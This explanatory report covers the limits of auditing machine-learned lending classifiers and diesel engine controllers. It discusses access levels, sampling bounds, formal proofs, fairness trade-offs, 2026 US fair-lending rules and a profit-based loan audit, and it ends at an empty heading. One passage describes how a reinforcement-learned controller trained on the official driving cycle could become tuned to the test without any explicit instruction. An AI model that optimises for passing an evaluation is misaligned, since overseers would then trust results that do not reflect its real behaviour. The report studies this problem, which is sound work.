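# Limits of auditing machine-learned models for lending and emissions compliance

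## Learned models, audits and kinds of assurance

A learned model is a decision rule whose parameters are fitted to data rather than set by a programmer. Banks use such models to decide who gets credit, and many countries forbid discrimination by race or sex in those decisions. Engineers have begun to apply the same techniques to car engine software, where the law limits exhaust emissions. In both fields, supervisors must use a limited number of observations to judge how a system behaves in every case it will meet, including cases nobody has tried. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, analysed tampered diesel software and unfair decision systems with the same mathematical framework. Auditors can send test queries, ask for explanations, inspect a model's internals, or demand a formal proof or a cryptographic certificate. Each method establishes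 something different and rests on assumptions that an audit report can easily leave unstated.

### A loan classifier and a diesel controller

A lender might use a classifier that takes a loan application (income, debts, years in the current job) and returns "approve" or "deny". To build it, the lender collects records of past loans with known outcomes and picks a type of model, such as a neural network. A training algorithm starts from arbitrary parameter values and adjusts them in small steps so that the predicted repayments match the recorded outcomes more closely. The trained model gives each applicant a score, and the lender approves applicants who score above a cut-off.

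The diesel controller gets its parameters differently. A diesel engine produces less nitrogen oxide when part of the exhaust flows back into the cylinders, because this lowers the peak temperature, but too much recirculation produces soot. Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues (2026), in *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to strike the balance. The network reads the engine speed and the fuel injected per stroke, and it outputs a correction to the target for fresh air. The control unit then moves the recirculation valves, the throttle and the turbocharger to reach that target. Training proceeded by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with a numerical reward after each step:

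$$R = -\alpha_1 \dot m_{\mathrm{NOx}} - \alpha_2 \dot m_{\mathrm{soot}} - \alpha_3 |\Delta p_{\mathrm{boost}}|$$

The first two terms penalise the flow of nitrogen oxides and soot, and the last penalises deviation from the desired boost pressure. The engineers choose the weights $\alpha$ by hand. Over 295 hours of engine operation, with a real control unit connected to a simulated engine, the algorithm shifted the parameters towards settings that earned more reward. Kampmeier and colleagues then converted the network into a look-up table, because production cars still use such tables and a neural network is hard to explain. In other research prototypes, a network performs the whole control function, which is harder to inspect.

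In hand-written software, a rule such as "deny if debts exceed 40% of income" is a line of code that an inspector can find and ask who wrote. The loan classifier's code consists of multiplications and additions that would look the same in a fair model and an unfair one. The two models would differ in their learned weights, and a disadvantage for women may be spread over thousands of these weights through inputs that merely correlate with sex.

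Something similar is true of the controller. The reward above contains no legal limit and no reference to a test. But the controller was trained on a 430.9-second segment of the official laboratory driving cycle, at an average of 37.6 km/h. Training changed the table considerably in the regions that drive visited often and hardly at all in those it visited rarely or never. The untouched regions keep the old hand-made calibration, which is reassuring, but a network that replaces the whole function has no such fallback. It could end up tuned to the official test without anyone having written an instruction to do that, and an inspector who searched the code for a branch that recognises the test would find none.

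### What a model-level audit measures

A model-level audit examines the model itself, by queries or by inspection, to judge whether it meets a rule. The model owner is the firm that builds or deploys the model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, state the rule in a general form, using a function $g$ that assigns a number to every model $f$, where $f$ is compliant if and only if $g(f) \le 0$.

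For lending, the measure that researchers use most is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

$$\Delta(f) = \left|\,P(f(x)=1 \mid A=1) - P(f(x)=1 \mid A=0)\,\right|$$

Here $x$ is an application, $f(x)=1$ means approval, and $A$ indicates whether the applicant belongs to the protected group. If a bank approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the rule becomes $g(f) = \Delta(f) - \varepsilon$. The measure is convenient because it doesn't require knowing who would have repaid. It is not itself the legal test for discrimination, and it depends on who applies, so the same classifier can have a small gap in one city and a large one in another.

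The gap is a difference of averages, but other rules concern the worst case. Individual fairness requires that similar applicants get similar decisions, and Cen and Alur write it as a maximum over all pairs of applicants. For the diesel controller, $g$ could be the highest emission over a stated set of driving conditions, minus the permitted limit. The distinction matters for testing because a random sample estimates an average well but can easily miss the one input that produces the maximum.

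### Levels of access

How much an auditor can learn about a model, or about a single decision such as a loan classifier's rejection of a particular applicant, depends on the access the owner allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access.

With black-box access, the auditor can submit a loan application, change an entry such as the applicant's sex, and submit it again, but sees only the decisions. Grey-box access adds some internal information, typically the score, so the auditor can tell a narrow denial, such as 0.48 where approval needs 0.50, from a clear one. With white-box access, the auditor also sees the model's weights and its activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes to produce the score. The auditor can then calculate how much a small change in each entry would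 move the score, and can retrain the model to see what changes.

Casper and colleagues treat access to the training data and training procedure as a separate kind, which they call "outside-the-box" access. It would show the auditor the past loans, how many went to women, and what objective the lender optimised, but not what happens to this applicant. Cen and Alur stress that one set of training data can produce many models, some discriminatory and some not, depending on the choices made in developing them. The same is true of the training procedure and of the model's architecture without its weights.

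The terms "white-box" and "grey-box" have no standard definitions. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access, and uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has the logs of a deployed system but not its internals. A claim that an audit was "white-box" is therefore unclear unless the reader knows which definition applies.

*Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and full access to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. Cen and Alur conclude that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, while Casper and colleagues consider it insufficient for a rigorous audit. These positions are closer than they sound, because Cen and Alur grant that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or practices, and Casper and colleagues worry most about rare failures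 in large general-purpose systems, where auditors can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

Recent experiments suggest that how much access helps an auditor depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and then trained neural networks to estimate each one's demographic parity gap. Access to the hidden layers reduced the error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03, as expected, since the gap is defined on the outputs alone. More queries, up to 100 per estimate, reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was large enough. In another task, the auditor had to determine whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to some other input. An auditor that saw only decisions did no better than chance, however many queries it made, but access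 to scores and internal values clearly improved its performance. The classifiers had five inputs and synthetic data, so the figures will not carry over to a bank's models, though the reason behind them should.

Richer output does not always speed up an audit. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) covers a related gap that compares only applicants with a good true outcome. For one model, the audit took an average of 2,711 queries with decisions alone and 1,060 with scores. With raw, unscaled scores, the audit was on average still inconclusive within the available budget.

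### Four strengths of assurance

The weakest result an audit can deliver is that none of the inputs the auditor tried revealed a violation. This result assumes little beyond honest answers, but it supports hardly any conclusion about other inputs. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) calls most current audits "detection" audits because the auditor must witness misconduct to prove it. Proving the absence of misconduct this way would require probing every possible input.

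A statistical bound is more informative. If the auditor draws enough applicants at random from each group and compares the approval rates, the estimated gap will, with high probability, be within $\varepsilon$ of the true gap. Yan and Zhang (2022), whose example in *Active Fairness Auditing* is a regulator auditing a lending company, note that the number of queries needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many. The bound also requires stronger assumptions. The sample must come from the population that the lender will actually serve, the answers must be the model's real outputs, and the model must not change.

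That last assumption fails if the owner deploys a different model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, give an example with two groups of six people. The audited model approves four people in the first group and two in the second, so the gap in approval rates is one third. A second model makes the same decisions for everyone the auditor checked but approves five in the first group and one in the second, which widens the gap to two thirds. A larger sample does not necessarily prevent this. Yan and Zhang construct a case in which the auditor checks half of one group and estimates the gap accurately, but the owner can still change it by up to one half afterwards.

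A manipulation-proof audit has an error bound that is meant to hold even if the model's owner is dishonest. Its estimate must stay within $\varepsilon$ of the true value for every model in the owner's declared family that gives the same answers on the audit set (the inputs on which the auditor checks the model). The auditor must know the family, for example linear classifiers, and the family must be limited enough that answers on some inputs constrain the answers on others. The owner must also be unable to change answers already given. Such a bound covers only the kind of dishonesty it was designed for. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) derives the minimum number of outputs a provider would have to alter to bring a failing gap below the threshold.

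Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for all inputs in a stated range. For the loan classifier, it might establish that changing only the recorded sex never changes the decision. For the controller, it might establish that the air target never leaves a permitted band. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". Those assumptions are considerable. The specification (the exact statement proved) must express what the law demands, the range must cover real use, the mathematical model must match the software in service, and the proof tool must make no mistakes. A proof about the air target also establishes nothing about nitrogen oxides without a model of the engine.

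These kinds of assurance do not form a single scale from weak to strong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out eleven levels, from no quantitative guarantee through various kinds of testing to a proof that humans can read and check, all relative to a model of the world. But these levels do not cover the case where an owner replaces the audited model afterwards. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) also warns that a proof of a narrow specification is not stronger than a statistical guarantee over a broad one. For example, a loan classifier that ignores the recorded sex passes the proof just described, but it can still have a large demographic parity gap because other inputs correlate with sex. A regulator who cares about that gap learns more from a decent random sample than from the proof.

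### Why a guarantee is hard to reach

The argument that no audit method alone can guarantee a deployed model's compliance has four premises.

1. *A legal duty must become a checkable property.* Somebody has to choose the measure, the population and the tolerance. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software, shows how much this can leave open. Its rules ask for enough data to be "statistically significant" but, as Cen and Alur point out, do not say which hypothesis the auditor should test. Statistical significance can refute a presumption of compliance but never confirm it. Biewer and colleagues face the same choices with exhaust software, where their formal contract has to fix what counts as standard behaviour and how far a car may depart from it.

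2. *The check covers limited inputs or a simplified model.* Queries reach a finite number of applicants, and a laboratory drive reaches a finite number of engine states. A proof can cover a whole range, but of a mathematical object that stands in for the real system.

3. *The owner may respond to the check.* An owner who knows the measure has a reason to do well on it, and doing well on it is not the same as complying. Outright deception is only the extreme case, as the controller trained on a piece of the official driving cycle makes plain.

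4. *The deployed system may differ from the audited one.* Lenders retrain models and move cut-offs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes four assurance levels for audits of leading AI companies, treats such "configuration drift" as a standing source of error. At its lowest level auditors take the company's word for most things, and only from the second do they verify that the model they examined is the one in use. Even for the highest level, it grants that no verification regime provides absolute guarantees.

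If the premises hold, an audit shows whether the model the owner presented has a chosen property on the inputs covered, whereas compliance requires the system in service to meet a legal duty in all uses. Some premises are weaker than others. A small enough model may allow a proof over its entire input range, a simple enough model family limits what the owner can change unnoticed, and cryptography may be able to tie the audited model to the deployed one. The first premise looks hardest to remove, because no technique can determine what a statute means. The argument covers each method only on its own, so it leaves open how much assurance a combination could provide.

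Violations can be detected even when compliance cannot be guaranteed. If two applications differ only in sex and receive different decisions, a claim of equal treatment is false, whatever the classifier does elsewhere. If a lender approves 60% of a random thousand men and 40% of a random thousand women, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Investigators eventually caught Volkswagen's diesel software, although no procedure at the time guaranteed that they would. The law has to settle whether to presume compliance when doubt remains. Cen and Alur show that an auditor who presumes compliance gives the model's owner a reason to hand over as little data as possible, whereas under the opposite presumption the owner has to produce the evidence.

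## What counts as compliance in lending

Two federal statutes govern discrimination in US lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 applies to all credit, from mortgages to personal loans, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 applies to housing, including home loans. Both forbid lenders to discriminate by race, religion, national origin or sex, and each also covers some other characteristics. Neither sets a numerical threshold that an auditor could compare with a model's output. Whether ECOA covers unintended discrimination is also disputed, and the question returned to the courts in 2026.

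### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment is a decision based on a protected characteristic. The clearest case is a model that takes race or sex as an input, which an auditor with access to the list of inputs can quickly rule out. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements ECOA through Regulation B. The regulation's official commentary, as revised in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), allows a credit scoring system to use age under certain conditions but no other protected characteristic. In the CFPB's view, scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment.

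Compliance is harder to judge when a model uses a proxy for race, such as postcode. A lender that scores applicants from certain postcodes lower because of the race of the people who live there is treating people differently by race. Another lender could have an identical model but use those postcodes only because they predict default. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs evidence of the lender's reasons, such as design documents.

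A neutral practice has a disparate impact when it burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. A minimum loan amount, for example, might exclude far more Black than White applicants. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, describe how such a claim proceeds. The plaintiff identifies a specific practice and shows that it produces a statistically significant disparity. The lender must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate aim, and in lending, courts have accepted only judging creditworthiness as a sufficient aim. They have rejected "market forces" as a justification, so a lender could not defend higher rates for women by showing that women shop around less. Courts have not yet applied these principles to algorithmic pricing, though Coots and colleagues expect them to apply there too.

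### Regulation B after July 2026

From 1977, Regulation B cited the legislative history of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as evidence that Congress wanted courts to apply an "effects test" (the older name for disparate impact) to credit. The National Consumer Law Center notes that this wording stayed largely unchanged until 2026.

The CFPB's final rule, published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July 2026, replaced the sentence with its opposite, that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. Under the new commentary, neutral criteria are unlawful only where they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected characteristic. So a classifier that disadvantages women through correlated inputs does not violate ECOA, as the CFPB now reads it, if nobody intended that effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair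 Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), the agency will no longer use disparate impact under the statute.

The CFPB reads ECOA as banning only intentional discrimination, because ECOA lacks the kind of wording the Supreme Court relied on in 2015 when it held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. That wording refers to consequences, forbidding anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race. ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on a protected basis.

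Opponents of the rule pointed to a weakness in this argument. The section of the Fair Housing Act on home loans has no phrase about consequences either, yet the Court read it to cover disparate impact. The CFPB answers that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race. That exemption would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful, and ECOA has no comparable exemption. Opponents also cite a 1976 Senate report, which left courts and agencies "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB considers that report too weak to outweigh the statute's text.

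Courts, not the regulation, decide whether ECOA covers disparate impact. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. By the CFPB's count, two federal courts of appeals have found that the Act does cover it, with little analysis of the text, and two more have assumed so without deciding. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations challenged the rule in federal court in Massachusetts, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from NCLC, which represents them. Law360 describes this as the second suit against the rule in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. News coverage up to early December mentions no ruling.

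Disparate impact still applies outside ECOA. It covers home loans because the Supreme Court's decision on the Fair Housing Act still stands, and an agency cannot repeal that decision by regulation. Some states have their own rules. Fourteen state attorneys general declared in September that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, including in lending, as Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

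An auditor has to know what kind of loan the model covers and in which state. A mortgage model with a large unexplained disparity may break federal law even if nobody intended the disparity. Whether a personal-loan model with the same disparity is legal depends on state law and on whether the courts accept the CFPB's reading of federal law.

### Four statistical translations

Researchers have proposed many measures of non-discrimination. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) sorts those used in credit scoring into three families, which compare decisions, error rates, and the reliability of predictions. Individual fairness is a fourth family.

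As before, $f(x)=1$ means the lender approves application $x$, and $A$ is the applicant's group. Let $Y=1$ if the applicant would default and $Y=0$ if they would repay, and let $s(x)$ be the model's predicted probability of default.

| Measure | Requirement | What the auditor must know |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $P(f(x)=1 \mid A)$ is the same in both groups | Decisions and group membership |
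| Equal error rates | $P(f(x)=0 \mid Y=0, A)$ and $P(f(x)=1 \mid Y=1, A)$ are each the same in both groups | Decisions, group membership, and who would have repaid |
| Calibration | $P(Y=1 \mid s(x)=r, A)=r$ for every score $r$ in both groups | Scores, group membership, and who would have repaid |
| Individual fairness | Similar applicants get similar decisions | A definition of "similar" |

Calibration means that predicted risks match actual default rates in each group. Of the women with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% default, and the same holds for men. The first two measures depend on the lender's cut-off as well as on the model. Atif and Giudici point out that moving the cut-off can make the same scores look more or less fair, and a lender may move it for strategic business reasons.

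Demographic parity, calibration and individual fairness each resemble part of the legal test. A disparate-impact claim starts with a difference in outcomes, much like a demographic parity gap. The lender's defence is creditworthiness, which is closer to calibration, so a large demographic parity gap can start a case without deciding it. The ban on disparate treatment resembles the version of individual fairness that requires a model to treat two applicants the same if they differ only in a protected trait. Software can sometimes prove that a given model has this property.

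### Why the measures conflict

Alexandra Chouldechova published a short identity in 2017 that shows the problem. Call a prediction "positive" if the model predicts default and the lender denies the loan. Then

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \cdot (1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

The symbols, each measured within one group, are:

- $p$, the base rate: the share of applicants who would default
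- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of denied applicants who would indeed have defaulted
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender denies

The identity follows from counting. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 10% would default (the base rate). Of the applicants the lender denies, 60% would have defaulted (a PPV of 0.6), and the lender approves 30% of would-be defaulters (an FNR of 0.3). The lender therefore denies 70 of the 100 would-be defaulters. Those 70 are 60% of all denials, so there are about 117 denials, including about 47 of the 900 people who would have repaid. That is a false positive rate of 5.2%. In a second group of 1,000 with a base rate of 20% and the same PPV and FNR, the lender denies 140 of 200 would-be defaulters and about 93 of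 800 creditworthy applicants, or 11.7%. Creditworthy applicants in the second group are more than twice as likely to be denied, even though a denial is equally reliable in both groups.

To make the false positive rates equal, the lender would have to let PPV or FNR differ. More data or training can't remove this choice, because the identity is arithmetic. The choice matters more when the base rates are further apart. In the audit described below, 13.4% of Black borrowers and 10.7% of White borrowers defaulted, and the same calculation gives false positive rates of 7.2% and 5.6%. A regulator with a tolerance of two percentage points could accept this difference.

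Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for scores, without any cut-off. They required calibration in each group, the same average score in both groups for people who would repay, and the same average score in both groups for people who would default. Call these two averages $u$ and $v$. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

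$$p = (1-p)\,u + p\,v, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad u = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-v)$$

If two groups have different base rates but the same $u$ and $v$, the equation can hold for both only when $v=1$ and $u=0$. The model would then give every future defaulter a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. The two exceptions are therefore perfect prediction and equal base rates. The three researchers also showed that a model can come close to meeting all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Credit models are far from perfect prediction, so equal base rates are the only realistic exception in lending.

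Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ between groups. If error rates are equal, the difference in approval rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by $(1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR})$. With base rates of 10% and 20%, an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 30%, the gap is 6.5 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the model does no better than chance. A lender could force approval rates to match by using a different cut-off for each group, but then two applicants with the same score would get different answers because of their race. That violates individual fairness and is also disparate treatment.

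An auditor can still test any one of these properties. But if the model's owner can choose the measure after seeing the results, they can often find one that the model passes.

### Three gaps in the evidence

Even with the measure settled, the auditor usually lacks some of the data it needs.

Auditors usually have to estimate race, because US lenders may not ask applicants for their race or sex when the loan is not a mortgage. They typically use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood. It gives a probability for each group, for example 70% White and 20% Black. Regulators including the CFPB and the Department of Justice have used BISG, and industry commenters on the 2026 rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still use such analysis to check themselves.

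Errors in these estimates tend to make real differences look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants. If a quarter of those labelled Black are White, and 5% of those labelled White are Black, the auditor will see approval rates of 79% and 65%, a gap of 14 points instead of 20. This assumes that mislabelled people are typical of their own group. They may not be, since a Black family in a mostly White suburb may have an above-average income, and the direction of the error is then harder to predict. Coots and colleagues cite research which found that such estimates can substantially understate racial disparities.

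A lender's records don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 540 of them repay. The false positive rate, meaning the share of applicants who would repay but were rejected, depends on the other 400. It is zero if all of them would have defaulted and 43% if all would have repaid, and the records are compatible with anything in between. Lenders also tend to train their models only on accepted applicants, as Atif and Giudici note, so a model may be least reliable for the kinds of applicants the lender has always turned down. An auditor can narrow the range by looking at how rejected applicants repaid other lenders, or by persuading the lender to approve a few of them at random, but both are costly.

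When groups differ in risk, a higher default rate among one group's borrowers does not show that the lender held that group to a lower standard. Suppose a lender predicts risk perfectly and approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. In one group, half of the approved applicants have a risk of 2% and half have a risk of 8%, so 5% of them default. In another group, every approved applicant has a risk of 8%, so 8% default. If the lender had secretly applied a stricter cut-off of 9% to the second group, the default rates would be the same, and that group would still look favoured.

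A lender's standard shows in how it treats the marginal applicant, who only just gets a loan, but a default rate is an average over all borrowers, including those well inside the cut-off. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

### An audit of 79,251 personal loans

Coots and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by using data from a large US online lender whose software approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. Their main data set covers 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and includes monthly repayments and all the risk variables the lender's model used. The lender estimated race with BISG and sex from first names. It could not estimate race for 14.6% of the borrowers or sex for 17%.

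The usual tests would have done little to show whether the model misjudged one group of borrowers. Black borrowers paid an average interest rate of 20.2% and White borrowers paid 19.4%, but the difference might simply reflect risk. To address this, auditors often adjust for risk factors in a regression. Because this model never received race as an input, a regression that adjusted for all its inputs would find no effect of race, even if the model badly misjudged one group.

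Coots and colleagues compared profits instead, an idea that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices each loan according to its true risk, higher interest should make up for higher losses, and loans to different groups should earn about the same. A group whose loans earn more than others has paid too much for its risk. As the measure of profit they used the internal rate of return, the rate $r$ at which the repayments $c_t$, discounted to the start of the loan, equal the amount lent $L$:

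$$L = \sum_t \frac{c_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

When each group's payments were pooled, loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, and loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. So Black borrowers and men got relatively favourable terms for their risk, and women got relatively unfavourable ones. An auditor who looked only at average interest rates would have concluded the opposite about Black borrowers.

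The most likely explanation is that the lender's model estimated risk inaccurately, but the lender withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues could not check this directly. They trained their own model on the same variables, without race or sex. It underestimated how often Black borrowers would default, slightly overestimated women's risk of default, and was well calibrated for men and the other racial groups.

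That result strictly concerns the reconstruction, not the lender's model. To connect the two, they reasoned that the interest rate should rise with the lender's own estimate of risk, so borrowers who pay the same rate should default about equally often. At a given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. This is good indirect evidence, though the lender's score itself would have settled the question. An outside regulator can run the same check with only interest rates and defaults.

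### The assumptions behind the profit test

Equal profits are a sign of fair pricing only if the lender aims for equal profits, and this lender set higher target returns for riskier loans. Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups and had some of the highest targets, so the policy should have made their loans more profitable. Accounting for the policy therefore strengthens the finding. If these groups had been safer than average, the policy alone could have explained their lower returns.

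Borrowers also choose which offers to accept. If men and Black applicants shopped around more and took only good offers, their loans would earn less even with perfect pricing. Using a second data set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, Coots and colleagues estimated what each group's loans would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer. The pattern remained. This check is less secure than the one on risk because it takes a simple linear model fitted to people who took loans and applies it to people who did not.

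A lender might also charge more to customers who seem willing to pay more. Profits would then differ even if the lender judged risk correctly. Coots and colleagues do not regard this as a flaw in the test, because courts have refused to accept market forces as a justification. But an auditor cannot tell from a profit gap alone whether the cause is a bad model or a deliberate pricing strategy.

The test also assumes that what borrowers repaid reflects what the lender could have expected. These loans ran from 2019 into 2022, through the pandemic. If job losses or relief payments affected the groups differently, returns would have diverged even if the lender had priced the loans sensibly with what it knew in 2019. The calibration check doesn't remove this doubt, since it uses the same loans. Coots and colleagues cite similar errors in other credit scores, which make it less likely that the pandemic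 explains everything, but data from another period would be better evidence.

The test covers pricing but not approval, so a lender that rejected minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly would show equal profits across groups and pass. Group averages can also hide errors that cancel out, for example if a lender overcharged older women and undercharged younger ones. The race estimates add uncertainty, although assigning each borrower to the most likely group gave similar results. The test therefore works best in the role its designers propose, as a first indicator of where a regulator should look more closely. It needs only repayment records and estimated demographics.

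### A correction the law forbids

Coots and colleagues then added the estimates of race and sex to their model. This barely changed its ability to rank borrowers by risk. The chance that it would score a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter rose from 66.5% to 66.7%. But its predictions now matched the actual default rates in every group. They estimate that if the lender used such a model, approval rates would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men, and rise by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men.

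A lender that calibrated its model by race and sex would be basing decisions on those characteristics, which is disparate treatment. Congress wrote the ban on using them with biased loan officers in mind, but in this case the ban preserves a pricing error at women's expense. It also protects Black borrowers from higher rates and more denials. People will disagree about whether correcting the model would be an improvement, because a calibrated model would charge Black borrowers more for a risk that may itself stem from past discrimination, and no fairness measure can determine whether that is just.

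The July 2026 rule changes the lender's incentives. Personal loans fall outside the Fair Housing Act, and the CFPB reads ECOA as allowing an unintended overcharge but prohibiting the correction, so a lender that wants to avoid federal trouble would leave the error alone. But if the courts hold that ECOA covers disparate impact, the lender could face a claim whether or not it corrects the model this way. Lenders may be able to close the gap lawfully by finding further predictors of default that don't rely on race or sex, but Coots and colleagues could not say what those predictors would be or whether lenders could collect them.

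## What a finite test can show

If a regulator has settled on a measure, the lender answers every query honestly, and the model does not change, an auditor can estimate averages over large groups quite well from a sample of applicants. Rare failures and small groups are much harder to assess, and soon require an unrealistic number of tests.

### The margin of error on an approval gap

An auditor draws $n$ applicants at random from each of two groups and submits their applications. Each decision counts as 1 (approve) or 0 (deny). If the model approves a share $p$ of a group, a single decision has variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ decisions has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The two samples are independent, so their variances add up, and the standard error of the estimated demographic parity gap is

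$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

In about 95% of random samples of applicants from two groups, the estimated gap in approval rates lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap. With 500 applicants per group and approval rates of 60% and 50%, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points, so the auditor reports a gap of 10 points, plus or minus about 6.

That is enough to rule out equal approval rates. But if the regulator tolerates a gap of 5 points, the auditor can't tell whether the lender complies, because the interval runs from about 4 to 16. The sample needed for a margin of $m$ follows from setting $1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$ equal to $m$:

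$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)\bigr]}{m^2}$$

For a margin of 1 point, the auditor needs about 18,800 applicants per group. If the true gap were 5.5 points, the auditor would need a margin of half a point to distinguish it from the tolerance, which takes roughly 75,000 applicants per group. Many lenders don't have that many applicants in a year. Whatever tolerance the regulator picks, an audit of realistic size will be inconclusive when the true gap is close to it.

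The margin of error also covers only random sampling error. If the auditor has inferred race wrongly or sampled the wrong population, more data will narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

Some rules require that a certain failure never happens. Suppose an auditor takes 3,000 random applications, switches the recorded sex in each, and finds that the decision never changes. If the true failure rate is $q$, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ tests is $(1-q)^n$. The auditor can reject, at 95% confidence, every rate for which that probability is below 5%. The highest rate that survives is

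$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes every test, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about three divided by the number of tests. For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.1%. A lender with a million applications a year could therefore be treating as many as 1,000 of them differently by sex. To get the bound down to one in a million, the auditor would need three million tests without a failure.

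The bound applies to the average failure rate over the distribution tested. Suppose one applicant in 2,000 is a woman over 60 applying for her first loan, and the model fails for every one of them. A random sample of 3,000 applications would contain none of these women about 22% of the time. An auditor who suspected the problem could find it at once by testing such applications directly, but random sampling doesn't identify which group to test. The bound doesn't cover applicants from outside the distribution. Similarly, testing the diesel controller on 3,000 engine states drawn from the official driving cycle puts no bound on its failure rate at motorway speeds.

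### Small and overlapping groups

A model can treat men and women equally, and Black and White applicants equally, and still treat Black women badly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example. Race and sex are independent and evenly split, and a classifier approves every Black man and every White woman, and no one else. It therefore approves 50% of each sex and 50% of each race, but no Black women.

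Auditors can also check combinations of traits, but the groups shrink quickly. Dividing 10,000 applicants by five categories of race, two of sex and four of age produces 40 groups with an average of 250 members. However, a racial group that makes up 1% of applicants splits into groups of about 12 people, and an approval rate near 50% measured on 12 people has a margin of error of 28 percentage points.

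In an experiment reported in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), the test certified an artificial gap of 15 points in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members, and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a subgroup as unresolved if the sample is too small to certify a gap, and reporting the smallest gap the audit could have detected. It suggests looking at other kinds of evidence, such as the features the decision procedure uses and the firm's documented practice, if someone suspects harm in such a subgroup.

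Fixed thresholds make the problem worse. The four-fifths rule, common in US employment law, flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that such rules raise false alarms in small groups, where the rates are mostly noise, and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara instead proposes a standard large-sample test for groups that are large enough, and Bayesian inference, which combines the data with prior assumptions, for those that are not. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues, however, that Bayesian estimates, though they may be more accurate, do not allow the same statistical analysis as a confidence interval. Both approaches are still limited by how little data a group of 12 applicants provides.

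### Bounds for many groups at once

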